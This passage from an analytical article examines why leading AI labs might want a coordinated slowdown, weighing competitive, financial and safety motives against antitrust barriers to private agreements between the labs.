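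Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first. His position is coherent, but it is openly an argument for preserving democracies' lead, though not Anthropic's. This position also makes his third step harder, because a government that expects to stay behind under an agreement gains little by signing it. He praised a smaller measure, a September agreement between the White House and China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

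Smaller developers worry that safety rules would burden them more than the leaders. If outside evaluators, audits and safety reports cost every developer $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its recent rate, but 10% for a developer with revenue of $500 million. Rules meant to slow the leaders could therefore drive out the competitors most likely to replace them.

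Anthropic's scaling policy proposes that whoever decides which developers must submit safety analyses should try to spare smaller ones unnecessary burdens. Exempting small developers would meet most of the objection that the requirement burdens them, although a small company that trained a very dangerous model would need the same scrutiny as a large one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also defends competition, on the grounds that it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

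### Relief from costs

The labs might also want a slowdown because they can't afford the race, and a rule that applied to all of them would let each spend less. The timing makes this plausible for OpenAI, which made its proposal while its revenue growth was stalling and investors were hesitating over a new funding round.

The explanation doesn't fit Anthropic well. The company called for a coordinated pause in June, in a quarter when it made an operating profit, and it delayed its next model less than two weeks after raising $81 billion. Altman had also backed pacing in September, before OpenAI's troubles were widely known.

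A slowdown also wouldn't release either lab from its long-term contracts for computing power. If slower progress made customers less willing to pay, the labs would earn less and still owe nearly as much. A lab that mainly needed financial relief would do better to renegotiate those contracts than to propose limits on its products' intelligence.

### The belief that only one lab is safe

Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, argues in a letter that the belief that only one lab can be trusted speeds up the race, even if everyone who holds it is sincere. People who believe this think that slowing down would give control of the future to someone more dangerous, so their fear of a catastrophe becomes a reason to go faster. Tan's model includes the same effect as the "saviour premium".

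Amodei writes that Anthropic's "race to the top" means showing that responsible practices work, so that customers and job applicants push other labs to adopt them. He denies that the strategy is to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

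Amodei also accepts that leading by example works better for the company in front, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers this a bad bargain because Anthropic's example draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and he thinks even the best of those practices are woefully inadequate. He also notes that, by Amodei's account, a lab can lead by example from second place, though less powerfully. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its speed and keep much of its influence.

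Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it fails to do so.

### Why the labs can't simply agree

If Altman and Amodei signed a contract to delay their next models by a year, they might be breaking the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and American courts usually condemn agreements to limit output without asking whether they had good effects. A company can face fines of $100 million or more, its managers can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

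Good intentions are a poor defence for an agreement to limit competition. An American engineers' society once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low-priced work would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that the society couldn't justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. Labs that agreed to slow down because racing was unsafe would be making a similar claim.

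Antitrust suspicion of agreements between competitors has some basis. In 1969 the US government accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls so that none of them would have to compete to make cleaner cars. The companies settled without admitting guilt. Labs could likewise use a safety agreement to avoid competing on safety. But antitrust law can also discourage useful cooperation. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to cut emissions by more than the Trump administration's proposed rules would have required. It dropped the case months later.

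The labs still have some freedom. Courts are more lenient towards shared technical standards than towards agreements to limit output. Each lab can also decide alone how fast to go, and Pachocki's proposal that each lab adopt common limits for itself may partly reflect this. Firms can keep prices high without an agreement because each expects the others to retaliate if it cuts its price. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep to a slower pace in much the same way. But if labs discussed their limits privately before adopting them, a court might find that they had reached an agreement.

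In September, Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. One remedy is a law that limits how quickly AI advances, since labs that obey it aren't making an agreement with each other that could violate antitrust law. A proposal in the US Senate would instead exempt agreements between the labs from antitrust law. That could work faster, because the labs could start before Congress decides on a limit.

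An exemption could also be abused. Labs that may legally discuss how fast to release models could easily go on to discuss prices, or set standards that only they can meet. To limit that risk, Congress could exempt only agreements that the labs publish and a regulator approves, and let the exemption expire unless Congress renews it.

Antitrust law explains why the labs haven't signed a private pact, but it doesn't excuse their failure to lobby for a common rule. American courts have protected joint lobbying since 1961, even by competitors who would profit from the law they want. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore send Congress a single draft bill with a specific speed limit. Instead, they made separate proposals in November and disagreed within days about how to measure speed.
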